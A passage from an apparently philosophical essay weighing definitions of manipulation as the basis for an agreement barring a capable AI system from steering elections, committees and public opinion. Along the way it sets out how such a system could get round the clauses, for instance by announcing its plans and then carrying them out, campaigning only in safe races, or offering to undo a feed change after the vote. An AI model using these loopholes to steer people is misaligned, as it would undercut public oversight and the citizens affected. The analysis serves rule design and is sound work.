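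Whitfield's definition covers the inverted chart, and also the default if the city thinks most households would otherwise stay on the cheaper tariff. It covers the post editor only if the slant is deliberate. Each version of the vote meets one half of the definition and fails the other. In the original version, the chair can easily deny her purpose, since somebody had to choose an order, but she isn't trying to make anyone vote against their wishes. In the disclosed version, Cara does vote against her favourite, but the chair has told everyone her purpose.

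### Disrespect for a person's capacity to choose

Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. One advantage of this definition is that it includes a reason to think manipulation is wrong. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein argues that manipulation insults people's dignity and replaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake. He doubts that any single definition can cover everything and offers his definition for an important set of cases.

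He also considers cases beyond one person manipulating another. His book *Manipulation* opens with an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week and found that people who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative posts themselves. The tariff example here is adapted from one of his eight test cases, in which a city makes clean energy the default.

The inverted chart clearly fails to respect visitors' capacity to choose. Whether the default also fails to do so is debatable. A later chapter of *Manipulation* compares some manipulators to thieves, and its examples include hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time. The city's default tariff costs more, but the letter includes the price and instructions for leaving. The writer using the post editor had a chance to reflect and approved the change, so the complaint has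 to come from readers who didn't know about the change.

For the ordered vote, the answer depends on what "respect" means. The chair treats the members' votes as tools, which is hardly respectful, but she leaves each member free to deliberate. If she has told them everything, it is difficult to say that she fails to respect any individual's capacity for reflection. She overrides two members' preferences, but this often happens to outvoted minorities.

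In an earlier version of his account, Sunstein said that manipulation does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection. Klenk objected that this depends on an unstated theory of how much is sufficient. The newer wording seems open to a similar objection, and whoever judged compliance would have to supply the missing theory.

### The verdicts compared

In the table, "stretched" means a definition fits only if one of its terms has a broader sense than usual, and "if deliberate" means it fits only if the company wanted the slant. The first row uses whichever version of the definition fits best.

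| Definition | Ordered vote | Same vote, disclosed | Undisclosed default | Inverted chart | Post editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or worsening reason | Stretched | No | Yes | Yes | Stretched |
| Hidden influence | Stretched | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | Stretched | Yes | Stretched |
| Pressure | No | Stretched | Stretched | No | No |
| Careless influence | Stretched | Stretched | Yes | Yes | If deliberate |
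| Concealed intention | No | No | Yes | Yes | If deliberate |
| Disrespect for capacity to choose | Stretched | No | Stretched | Yes | Stretched |

The definitions fail to cover cases for different reasons. The trickery definition does not cover the vote because no member acquires a faulty mental state. Whitfield's and Klenk's definitions do not cover an accidental slant in the post editor because nobody has an intention about the readers. They also do not clearly cover the original vote, because the chair has no causal effect on any member's choice and no individual target. She has to predict each member's vote, but she aims to influence the committee's decision.

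One could avoid these failures by giving up on strict definitions. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. In his view, cases resemble the standard examples to varying degrees, depending on features such as secrecy, exploiting weaknesses and getting into someone's head, and the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites them. The chair operates the committee rather like a machine, so Cohen could place the vote somewhere on his scale. His account may well be the best description of how people use the word, but a prohibition requires a clear boundary between manipulation and other influence, and Cohen says there is none. The dispute continues, and the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate between Cohen and Noggle for September 2026.

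### The psychiatrist who saw through the act

Individual-centred accounts have a better defence than the table suggests, because someone can manipulate a person by manipulating their situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from a 1978 paper by Joel Rudinow. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends he is about to kill himself. A police officer believes him, takes him to hospital and asks the psychiatrist to admit him. She sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone a police officer brings in on those grounds.

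The malingerer manipulated the officer by deceiving him. It seems right to say that he also manipulated the psychiatrist, although she believed nothing false, by arranging things so that the rules left her no choice. William Riker's examples of heresthetic, such as gerrymandering, seem much closer to her case than to the officer's.

Philosophers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve "manipulation" for a subset of influences on a person's inner state, while Barnhill also applies it to changing someone's attitudes by changing her situation or options. Noggle points out that the distinction is unclear. If Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does as he says, he changes her options, since she can no longer refuse and keep him as a friend. Yet he seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago interferes with Othello's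 when he leaves a handkerchief where Othello will misinterpret it.

If rules can make the psychiatrist a victim, perhaps they can also make a committee member one. But the psychiatrist does something she wouldn't otherwise have done, and nobody in the original vote does. Cara is a closer match in the disclosed version, where she votes against her favourite because of an arrangement she fully understands. However, she is the only member in this position, and every possible order puts some member in it, as the discussion of pressure showed.

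The example may also be convincing partly because of the lie. Suppose instead that the hospital has to admit anyone who asks twice, and a man truthfully says he isn't ill and asks twice. The psychiatrist is just as powerless, but it's less natural to say that he has manipulated her than that he has taken advantage of a bad rule. The chair who discloses everything resembles this man. Rudinow's example therefore shows that people can be manipulated without being deceived, but it doesn't show that manipulation can occur when nobody is deceived.

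### Small deceptions and ignorance about the arrangement

A defender could also argue that the collective case is just many individual ones. If the owner of the music website deceives each of 10,000 visitors slightly, he has committed 10,000 small wrongs, which together may be serious. This seems correct for the inverted chart and for a post editor that misrepresents what people's friends think, so an auditor would be wrong to consider each deception separately and dismiss it as trivial. The argument fails for the disclosed vote because no one is deceived.

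A group can also suffer from what its members don't know about one another. Klenk cites an example from Vladimir Krstić and Saville in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew the promise was false, and the Japanese knew that they knew. But the white soldiers couldn't be sure that it was false, or what their comrades believed, so trust between them broke down and the army withdrew the African American units. Klenk counts this as manipulation of the Americans, although nobody had believed the promise.

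The example is a useful precedent because an author whose definition centres on individuals accepts that a trick can work on the relations between people rather than on anyone's belief in what it says. But the trick still depends on ignorance, since it would have failed if all the soldiers had known what the others knew. In the disclosed vote, everyone knows what the others know, and the chair still gets her way.

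Hidden-influence accounts have the most promising defence. Their supporters can say that the committee members didn't know the chair had chosen the order to produce A, and that this ignorance is enough for manipulation. This would cover the original vote, the default and most search rankings. It might cover too much, since people rarely know why a shop put its bread next to the door or why a form lists one option first. One could limit the rule to arrangements chosen for their effect on the result, but an influencer could then comply by announcing the purpose. Yet a label and an advance warning did little to reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiments, and an announcement doesn't help Ben at all in the disclosed vote.

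The defender finally replies that the disclosed vote is an abuse of the chair's power over the agenda rather than manipulation, and that it would be clearer to say so. Sophie Gibert's general view supports this. She argues that manipulation, when wrong, is wrong because it infringes some other right, which in the committee might be a right to a fair procedure. The reply is persuasive as an account of how people ordinarily use the word "manipulation". But it means that a rule against manipulation wouldn't cover what the chair did, so anyone who wants to forbid it needs a rule about fair procedures.

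### Whether a machine can manipulate

The verdicts on the post editor depend partly on whether manipulation requires an intention. Even for humans, the requirement may be fairly weak. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to.

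Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests different content and notifications and keeps whatever makes people more likely to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could end up with methods that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation doesn't require intention, or that it does require intention and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Noggle expects many people to dislike both answers. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that machines manipulate in a looser sense, and Sven Nyholm suggests that their influence is "manipulation-like". One could also hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care.

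Hidden influence and Noggle's 2025 account, as worded, describe the influence itself, so an investigator can apply them to a machine without deciding whether it has a mind. To apply Noggle's 1996 account, however, the investigator has to know what the influencer considers ideal for other people, and a post editor may have no such ideals.

Klenk's definition falls in between. Disregard sounds like a state of mind, but he explains it partly through what the influencer would have done. A manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method hadn't revealed any reasons. An investigator can test this by giving an AI system two ways of getting people to accept a proposal, one that explains its merits and one that doesn't, and varying which works better. If the system always picks the more effective method, whether or not that method explains anything, its influence is careless in roughly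 Klenk's sense. The test works only if the system has a goal of influencing people, which an editor that slants posts by accident does not have.

Holding the designer responsible makes sense for today's products, but it fits badly with an agreement in which the AI system itself makes the promise. Such a system could hardly use a lack of intentions as an excuse, because making a promise requires the ability to intend. It could still have slants it never intended, as human editors do, and a definition of manipulation that requires an aim would not cover them.

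A drafter might try to be safe by joining all seven definitions with "or". The clause would clearly forbid the inverted chart and the undisclosed default. It would forbid the post editor's slant if it was deliberate, or if it was accidental and the adjudicator accepted the hidden-influence definition. It would forbid the ordered vote only on a generous reading, and the chair could make most of that reading inapplicable by announcing her plan. An adjudicator who still wanted to stop her would have to treat either every possible agenda as pressure or the committee itself as the victim.

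## Definitions that take a group or a situation as the target

Definitions made for individuals don't easily cover the chair who ordered the votes, but not everyone concludes that groups need their own definition. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, argues that a single account should explain an abusive relationship and a nationwide propaganda campaign equally well. He thinks Noggle's trickery account can do this if it also covers bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by people who don't care whether what they say is true. The addition helps with mass messages, because campaigners who send different claims to different voters may not care which are true. But the account still doesn't cover the chair who discloses everything.

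### Small chances and large numbers

In Benn and Lazar's view, an influencer manipulates a person if she changes his behaviour by undermining his ability to choose what serves his goals, for example by playing on his emotions or mental shortcuts. She can do this openly, since many weaknesses can be exploited even in people who know they have them. Benn and Lazar extend this idea to stochastic manipulation, which has a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a significant effect on the group. They think it exploits weaknesses in how groups decide, in particular people's failure to coordinate.

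Suppose a campaign reaches 10 million voters and has a 0.2 percent chance of switching each of them to the rival candidate. The expected number of switches is 20,000, which would move the margin by 40,000 votes. If the switches are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.998), or about 141, so the number of switches will fall between roughly 19,700 and 20,300 about 95 percent of the time.

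The campaigner's control over the total depends on that independence. If her messages worked only when a scandal broke, which had a one in ten chance of happening, and then switched 2 percent of voters, each voter's chance of switching would still be 0.2 percent. But she would have a 90 percent chance of switching nobody and a 10 percent chance of switching 200,000 voters. Each voter's chance of switching may also change with the size of the campaign. In the simulation by He and colleagues, the effect on opinion became detectable only at 40 AI agents. If real people respond similarly, a small trial that moves nobody is poor evidence that a large campaign would be harmless.

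The claim about coordination fits shopping better than voting. Suppose each customer who follows Amazon's Prime badge saves $2, but if most customers follow it, rival shops close and everyone later pays $5 more. A customer who ignores the badge loses her $2 and still can't keep the rival shops open. (Benn and Lazar suspect that the saving exists only because Amazon inflates the price of other products.) A voter who gives in to a slanted advertisement, however, has not obviously failed to coordinate with anybody. Perhaps the failure is that each voter has little reason to spend an evening checking claims, because her vote will almost certainly not decide the election, and so the electorate as a whole is careless even though no voter is being foolish. But this is true of every election, so it doesn't help identify the manipulative campaigns.

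The definition also doesn't cover the chair. She takes advantage of Ann, Ben and Cara's failure to coordinate, but in the original vote she has no chance of changing what any of them does.

### How badly the campaign wrongs each voter

Benn and Lazar hold that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong individuals. Their view rests on two bad features they find in manipulation, which are that it damages the victim's autonomy and that it shows disrespect by treating the victim as a subordinate. If an attempt succeeds, it damages autonomy equally whatever the odds were, but they say it shows less disrespect when the manipulator thought she would probably fail.

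Their argument for this is a reductio. Suppose a manipulator is almost certain to succeed with Flora and has one chance in 500 with Greg, and she succeeds with both. She also tries to manipulate 499 other people at the same odds as Greg, and fails each time. When success is mostly luck, a failed attempt can't be much less wrong than a successful one. So if she wrongs Greg as seriously as Flora, she wrongs each of the 499 almost as seriously too. That is hard to believe, because they have much weaker complaints than Flora does. Benn and Lazar conclude that the manipulator wrongs Greg less than she wrongs Flora.

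The weak step is the claim that success and failure differ little. The wrong to Greg is *a* + *d*, where *a* is the damage to autonomy, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds, and *d* is the disrespect, which depends on the odds. The wrong to each of the 499 is *d* alone, so the difference is *a*. If *a* is 50, and *d* is 50 when success is certain and 1 when it is very unlikely, the scores are 100 for Flora, 51 for Greg and 1 for each of the others. This result isn't absurd, and Greg's score is still about half of Flora's. If *a* is 5 and the disrespect to Flora is 95, Greg's score drops to 6. The reductio gives a good reason to think that low odds reduce the disrespect, but it can't establish how much they reduce the whole wrong, because that depends on how much of the wrong is disrespect.

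Benn and Lazar's more convincing reason for thinking the wrong is small is that Greg has very little at stake in his own vote, since switching it almost certainly made no difference to what happened to him. He does have to live under the government that the 40,000 votes put in power, but so do the millions of voters whom the campaign never swayed, so a complaint about that can't be a complaint about having his mind changed.

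Low odds also excuse the influencer less as her knowledge improves, because the disrespect depends on how likely she thinks she is to succeed. An average chance of 0.2 percent could come from 100,000 people with a 20 percent chance of switching and 9.9 million with none. Benn and Lazar describe advertisers who try to separate "persuadables" from "sure things" and "lost causes". A campaigner who can find the 100,000 gets the same 20,000 switches from far fewer attempts, each with a fairly good chance of working. Low odds would therefore seldom excuse an AI system that predicted people much better than today's advertisers do.

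An agreement based on this view would forbid the system from trying to change a group's decision significantly through many small effects on its members. An auditor would add up the expected effects of all the system's conversations instead of judging each conversation separately.

### Arranging a situation without giving reasons

In *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, Dowding and Oprea (2024) give an account centred on the influencer's honesty. They distinguish communicative influence, which gives people evident reasons, from situational influence, which arranges people's circumstances without giving them such reasons. They count either kind as manipulative unless it meets two conditions.

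The Suitable Reasons condition requires that the influencer herself regard the reasons she offers as supporting her claim, though they needn't be decisive for her. A teetotaller can recommend a local brewery's beer over a large manufacturer's for moral reasons she accepts, even though she will drink neither. A politician who cites a cold winter as evidence against global warming, knowing it is bad evidence, fails the condition.

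Testimonial Honesty requires a speaker to intend to provide relevant and truthful information and not hide information pertinent to her intentions. A company that falsely advertises junk food as nutritious does not meet this requirement, even though nutritional value would be a good reason to buy the food.

Both conditions concern the influencer, so an investigator can apply them without knowing what anyone else was thinking. For example, the British tax office added to its reminder letters a true statement that nine out of ten taxpayers pay on time, which raised the payment rate by 4.5 percent. To decide whether the letter was manipulative, the investigator would ask whether the officials believed the figure and thought it a suitable reason to pay. When a false story spreads through a network, on this account, people who sincerely pass it on manipulate nobody, but whoever invented it may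 have manipulated everyone it reached.

Undisclosed situational influence fails Testimonial Honesty, because an influencer who gives people no reasons can't be intending to inform them. Dowding and Oprea explicitly extend this to people who change an outcome without changing anybody's behaviour, such as agenda-setters and politicians who gerrymander districts. The chair who doesn't disclose her purpose therefore counts as a manipulator under the definition as it stands, and so does a cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level without saying why. Dowding and Oprea accept that the manager is manipulating people, but add that manipulation comes in degrees and that the salad placement involves very little.

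Dowding and Oprea measure the degree of manipulation with a hypothetical disclosure test. The investigator writes down what the influencer would say if she were fully honest, then considers how far the stated reasons are from reasons the influencer finds acceptable. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining how embarrassed she would be to make the statement. The investigator also considers whether the people affected would feel manipulated if they heard it.

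To explain her arrangement, the cafeteria manager would have to say that people tend to take the food at eye level and that she wants them to eat well. She could post this on a sign, and a customer who preferred chips would still take chips. If she had sold the best shelves to the highest bidder, she might be less willing to post the sign, and customers might resent the arrangement but still be influenced by it. A party that had gerrymandered would have to say that it had packed the other side's voters into a few districts to win more seats. It would presumably be embarrassed to say so, and its opponents would certainly feel manipulated, but knowing about the map would not make their votes count for more.

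But some people can state a manipulative purpose without embarrassment, because embarrassment also depends on temperament and political climate. In 2016 David Lewis, who co-chaired North Carolina's redistricting committee, proposed a map designed to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, and said he did not think an eleven-to-two map was possible. The underlying comparison of reasons doesn't help much either, since a politician who sincerely believes that the country needs her party will find her own reasons acceptable. An AI system might have no embarrassment to measure, or might have learned to state any purpose calmly.

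The reaction of the people affected is a better guide in such cases, but they will not all react the same way. Dowding and Oprea expect citizens to differ in how much manipulation they would accept for the sake of their welfare, and they let the average citizen's preference decide whether a mild nudge is acceptable in a given country. This is reasonable for a nudge toward salad, but for an electoral map it would allow a majority to approve the districts that keep it in power. A drafter would do better to ask whether the people who lose from an arrangement could accept the reason for it. Committee members who lose a vote could probably accept that the chair took proposals in the order they arrived, but not that she chose the order because she wanted A to win.

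On Dowding and Oprea's account, real disclosure can remove the manipulation altogether. Singapore, for example, makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out, and writes to citizens and permanent residents over 21 to tell them so. The account also does not cover the disclosed vote, because the chair has hidden nothing and has given Cara an accurate reason to vote for A in the first round. An agreement based on this account would therefore forbid the system to arrange options, information or contacts between people to influence a collective result unless it tells those people its purpose. This clause would cover much undisclosed steering, but a system could comply by publishing its plans and then carrying them out.

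### Institutions as victims

An adjudicator could also treat the committee as the victim, which makes sense if the committee is an agent in its own right. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents. Such a group forms views and pursues goals that can differ from its members', because its views depend partly on its procedure for combining their views.

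Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, use an example of this kind to argue that someone can manipulate an organisation. A company has put its workers' safety first for many years. It then goes into involuntary administration, and the administrator makes its production committee vote on separate proposals instead of on the overall plan. Any two of the three proposals are safe together, but all three are not. With three members, the votes could be:

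| | Cut safety engineers' hours | Delay maintenance | Raise output | Accept lower safety overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The committee decides to compromise safety although every member opposes doing so, and several workers die. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Collins and de Haan say that manipulation distorts the way an agent reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. The administrator does this to the company without distorting any member's reasoning. He means well, having seen the procedure succeed elsewhere. Collins and de Haan think an outsider can tamper with an organisation's internal structure and basic purposes in much the same way.

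Their definition might cover the disclosed vote, depending on the committee's rules. If the chair may choose the order of votes for any reason, her choice is part of how the committee decides, and she has distorted nothing. But if she has that power only so that meetings run smoothly, she has misused it, and the committee has a complaint whether or not she announced her plan.

Collins and de Haan still hold the company responsible for the deaths, partly because organisations should guard against manipulation. A philosophy professor can't be expected to prepare for a dean who hires brainwashers, but a company knows that others want to influence its decisions, and this one could have written worker safety into its constitution. By that standard, a parliament that signs an agreement about steering has plenty of warning and should protect its procedures. But how much protection is reasonable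 to expect depends partly on the means of manipulation, and a far more capable system may have means no parliament could anticipate.

The philosopher Lars Moen doubts that groups have minds to manipulate. In *Redundant Group Agency*, he points out that members often have a reason to misstate their views on minor questions to get their way on important ones, so the group may end up with false beliefs. In the example, Member 1 could have saved the workers by voting against the delay in maintenance, even though he favoured it. The committee's "view" on maintenance would then have reflected his tactics rather than what most members thought. If groups work this way, treating them as agents does little to explain or predict what they do. In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) argues that studying how the individuals interact undermines List and Pettit's case for real group agents. A drafter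 can probably stay out of this dispute, because an agreement can protect the committee's rules whether or not the committee has beliefs.

A harder problem is that most targets of collective steering are not group agents even by List and Pettit's standards. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), a group agent must be organised enough to pursue its goals flexibly. Its members must go along with an authorised spokesperson or some constructed voice, and the group must be able to make and keep commitments. A company can do all this. An electorate decides something every few years, but it can't change course in between or make commitments. The users of a music website and the participants in a public debate don't even have a procedure for deciding together.

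The definition can still cover elections if they are treated as part of how a state, which is a group agent, makes decisions. Someone who rigs the ballot then tampers with the state. Changing what citizens believe before they vote is less naturally described as tampering with the state, so the definition still excludes the slanted post editor.

An agreement based on this view would list institutions such as parliaments, courts and companies, and forbid the system to alter or misuse their procedures, structures or founding purposes. Protecting procedures alone could redirect influence instead of reducing it. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) shows in a general model of legislatures that the conditions that shield an institution from agenda manipulation are the same ones that expose it to capture by special interests. A system that could not change the order of votes might still reward legislators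 for voting a certain way.

### Power without accountability

Ben's strongest complaint about the disclosed vote may be that he can't challenge the order, propose his own or replace the chair, which has little to do with manipulation. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit calls this kind of relationship domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. For example, a kind master who leaves his slave alone still dominates him. Pettit counts manipulation, including fixing an agenda, as one way to interfere, so a definition of manipulation is still useful under his theory. The theory also explains why people might object to a power to steer them before anyone has used it.

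Benn and Lazar reach the related conclusion that the main problem with automated influence is its lack of legitimacy. The power to shape what whole populations see grew out of private business, so the only basis for calling it legitimate is that the people affected consented to it. But a person who clicks "agree" consents at most for herself, not for a community that has never decided how it wants its information arranged.

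This power can also do damage without changing any votes. Benn and Lazar use the example of the Cylons in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, robots that look exactly like humans and that a central controller can reprogram. If you suspected that some of your fellow citizens were Cylons, you would find it hard to debate with them in good faith, even if very few actually were. Benn and Lazar also object to the secrecy of technology companies, which know how well their influence works while everyone else has to guess.

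Domination depends on who can check a power, and legitimacy depends on who authorised it. Either problem can occur without the other, so an agreement needs to address both. A parliament could authorise an AI system to rank the country's news and then find it had no practical way to overrule the system. Users might also be able to switch off a ranking that nobody had authorised.

Either view makes proof easier in one respect, since an investigator doesn't have to show that 20,000 voters switched. Both also apply to steering that leaves people better informed or better off. However, a far more capable AI system would have the power to steer people whatever its aims, and it can't commit to being less capable. A drafter would have to turn the objection into duties, such as not running any channel that reaches a whole population unless a body answerable to that population can inspect it, refuse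 it and reverse its effects.

Benn and Lazar think these problems call for a central authority, but they are unhappy with both of the obvious candidates. They think leaving the power with the companies would entrench those companies' unaccountable authority, and that giving it to national governments, even democratic ones, would be worse.

### Editors, chairs and campaigners

One could object that definitions made for groups count ordinary public persuasion as manipulation. An honest leaflet that reaches 10 million voters and persuades 0.2 percent of them moves the margin as much as the slanted campaign did. If a small chance of influencing each person and a large total effect were enough for manipulation, every successful campaigner would be manipulating voters.

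Benn and Lazar could reply that each message in a manipulative campaign must be at least slightly manipulative. The leaflet would then not count, but this brings back the disputes over what counts as manipulating an individual. They could also reply that they are troubled by a few people having so much reach. If two rival campaigns each switch 20,000 voters, the margin stays roughly the same, whereas a campaign that nobody else can match moves it by the full 40,000. The second reply fits their argument better, but it makes the definition about power rather than manipulation.

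Dowding and Oprea's account separates these cases more easily. A campaigner who believes her own leaflet meets both conditions. A newspaper editor who leads with the story she thinks most important could say so, and her readers already assume it. If she leads with burglaries for a week because she wants the mayor to lose, she would find it harder to admit that in print. Dowding and Oprea also compare a nudge with the likely alternative, so a shelf arranged for customers' health may be acceptable if it replaces one arranged for the highest bidder. They insist on the same criteria for governments and private companies. An AI system could reasonably ask for similar treatment and question why the agreement forbids it to do what newspapers and political parties do every day. The best answer is probably that readers and voters have alternatives to those newspapers and parties and can eventually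 get rid of them.

The table applies each approach to the leaflet and to three of the earlier cases.

| What the agreement forbids | Ordered vote | Same vote, disclosed | Post editor with a deliberate, secret slant | Honest leaflet to millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chances with a large total effect | No | No | Yes | Yes, unless each message must also manipulate |
| Undisclosed arrangement of a situation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
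| Tampering with a group agent | If the chair misuses her role | If the chair misuses her role | No | No |
| Power that is unchecked or unauthorised | If members can't overrule her | If members can't overrule her | If the public can't check it | If nobody can answer it |

The leaflet becomes a much harder case if its author is an AI system far more persuasive than any human. Suppose the system believes everything it writes, states its purpose at the top, changes no institution's rules and persuades 20 percent of voters instead of 0.2 percent. It meets Dowding and Oprea's conditions, and its chance of success with each voter is too high for the manipulation to count as stochastic. The only remaining objection is that no one else could argue back with comparable effect. This would matter to someone who cares about citizens sharing power equally, but might not to someone who cares mainly about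 whether citizens' beliefs are true.

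## Choosing what a prohibition protects and the baseline it uses

Whether the persuasive but honest leaflet is objectionable depends on what one wants to protect, and a drafter has to decide that first. A clause against steering must specify the protected object, meaning the thing that the system may not shift. It must also specify a baseline, the state of affairs with which an adjudicator compares the result. These two choices settle many of the hard cases.

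### What the clause could protect

The shortest clause would protect outcomes: "The system shall not change the result of any election." It covers every method, honest or not. But whether the system breaches it depends partly on luck. A campaign that cuts the leader's margin by 10,000 votes changes the result if she was 8,000 ahead but not if she was 12,000 ahead, even though the campaigner did the same thing. A system that predicted margins well could campaign in safe races without breaching the clause, and build up support for the next election. The clause also forbids too much, since truthfully telling voters about a candidate's fraud conviction may change the result. And it doesn't protect the general climate of opinion, because that never produces a result on a particular date.

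A clause could instead protect the distribution of opinion. This covers slow changes such as the post editor's, but the clause has to protect the whole distribution, not just the average. Suppose half a population is at 0.3, the other half is at 0.7, and each camp listens only to itself. With the same settings as in the earlier example (λ = 0.2, *m* = 0.9), an editor that pulls posts towards 0.5 leaves the average at 0.5 but moves the camps to about 0.36 and 0.64. The gap between them shrinks by more than a quarter, and a clause that protected only the average would not cover this change.

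Some formal proposals have a similar gap. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI safety research should govern how systems change what people want. It would limit how far a system can move a person's expected preferences from what they would be under a baseline. If a number represents her preference, this limit can't distinguish an even chance of ending up fiercely for or fiercely against a policy from staying undecided, because the expected preference is the same in both cases.

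Protecting the existing distribution of opinion also protects mistakes. If 60 percent of people believe something false, a system that corrects them has shifted opinion. Kanwal and Tran have a separate condition that allows a system to reduce factual errors but not increase them. This helps where reliable evidence exists, but not with moral disagreement. The clause protecting opinion is also easy to get around, because it depends on which survey questions someone chooses. A system could leave people's views on crime and housing unchanged, but change the election result by making more of them think about crime when they vote.

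Options are easier to check, since an auditor can compare two lists. A clause that protects them covers the clerk who redesigned the ballot and the shopping assistant that leaves out a product, but not a chatbot that lists everything and praises one item. The clause also needs careful wording. The clerk steered the vote by adding an option, so a ban on removing options would not have stopped him. A system can also keep an unwelcome option on the list but put it on page 40. Kanwal and Tran's idea of "empowerment" is more promising than counting options. It measures how much a person's own actions affect which futures she can reach, so an option that nobody finds adds little to it.

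A drafter who worries mainly about information could protect the variety and independence of its sources. A standard way to count sources is 1 / Σ*s*², where *s* is each source's share of what people read. Ten newspapers with equal shares count as ten. If one has 55 percent and the other nine have 5 percent each, they count as about three. If the same AI system edits all ten, they have only one editor. Protecting variety and independence guards against a single slant that spreads everywhere, but not against the committee chair. A company could try to evade the rule by selling one system under ten names, so the count has to be based on who controls each source. Separate control isn't enough if the sources lean the same way, as the language models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested largely did.

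The remaining candidate is people's ability to notice a change and reverse it. Its advantage is that it takes no side on which opinions people should hold. It would require the system to keep the unedited posts, for instance, and to let the committee overrule its order of votes. But a right to reverse a change does little for people who have come to like the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more, so he won't press the button that would undo the change. A system could also comply in name only, by offering to restore the old feed the day after the election. And on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who had used the algorithmic feed had followed new accounts,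 so switching the feed off did not undo its effects.

An auditor can inspect options, sources and reversibility without first deciding who should have won or what the public should have thought, as she would have to when judging outcomes or opinions. She still needs a baseline to judge how many options or sources are enough.

### Compared with what

In the earlier example, a post editor that pulled posts towards 0.7 raised the population's average opinion to 0.543, a rise of 0.063 when measured from the original 0.48. If people had already been using other, equally strong editors that pulled posts towards 0.725, the average would have been 0.55, and the company that replaced those editors with its own could claim to have lowered it. The table gives the same editor's effect against five baselines.

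| Baseline | Average under the baseline | Effect of the new editor |
|---|---|---|
| No AI editor | 0.480 | +0.063 |
| The existing editors, which pull towards 0.725 | 0.550 | −0.007 |
| A "neutral" editor, which pulls towards 0.5 | 0.486 | +0.057 |
| The policy the company announced, a pull towards 0.7 | 0.543 | 0 |
| An editor voters approved, which moves posts a hundredth of the way to 0.7 | 0.488 | +0.054 |

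No measurement can settle which row is right. Carroll and Foote's paper holds that anyone who claims a system influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?" The paper's own baseline is how the person's preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing.

That baseline captures the system's whole effect, and a company can't make its system look better by comparing it with competitors' systems. It works best early on, because after ten years in which most people have written and read with AI, nobody will know what they would have thought without it. Doing nothing can also be harmful. Kanwal and Tran accept a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation but say that it fails where existing preferences come from discrimination, addiction or violence. If a candidate's brother owns the only newspaper, the public might also be freer with the AI system than without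 it.

Comparing the system with the status quo is more practical, because investigators can observe the status quo, but the status quo changes. If a clause lets a system shift average opinion by 0.01 a year from its current level, opinion can go from 0.48 to 0.58 in ten years without a breach. Fixing the comparison to a particular date prevents this, but the baseline then becomes outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems which hold users closely to their past preferences will fit a changing society less and less well. Similarly, if investigators used opinion in 1950 as the baseline, a system that only reported the news would appear to have manipulated opinion heavily.

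Random and chronological order both favour whoever posts more, although they are supposedly neutral and seem to avoid choosing a baseline period. Random order gives each post an equal chance, so a side that submits 80 of 100 posts gets about 80 percent of the places. Chronological order also favours whoever is awake when readers are. Both rules are still useful because neither depends on what a post is about, so an operator who uses them can't easily favour one side in a single dispute. They are much less useful for estimating what people would think if nobody influenced them.

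A policy announced in advance works well in an agreement because the parties can check whether the system followed it. Its weakness shows in the table, where the announced editor has no effect at all. An announcement protects people from surprises, which matters, but Ben still gets his last choice after the chair has told him exactly how she will arrange it.

Public endorsement is the only one of these baselines that addresses Benn and Lazar's complaint that nobody authorised this kind of power. It is also the easiest for a persuasive system to corrupt, because the public would judge that power by reading material the system had arranged.

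### The defence that some arrangement is unavoidable

A system accused of steering could reply that every baseline also arranges people's choices. Defenders of nudges make a similar argument. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surgeon must describe an operation as having a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent fatality rate, and if she gives both figures, one has to come first. Kanwal and Tran agree that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, but conclude that designers are responsible for the structure.

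Noggle's example of Jones, who bumps his rival off a crowded subway car, is a good reply to the argument that a particular influence is acceptable because some influence is unavoidable. If a system has to present things in some order, a clause that forbade every effect on opinion would forbid the system to operate, so the drafter shouldn't write one. But that doesn't show that the system may choose an order because of who would win.

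A drafter can turn this into a test by asking whether the influencer would have kept the same arrangement if it had the opposite effect. A surgeon passes if she always gives the survival rate first because her hospital requires it, but fails if she gives the survival rate for the operation she favours and the fatality rate for the alternative. With an AI system, an investigator can swap the candidates' names and policies and see whether the ranking rule changes.

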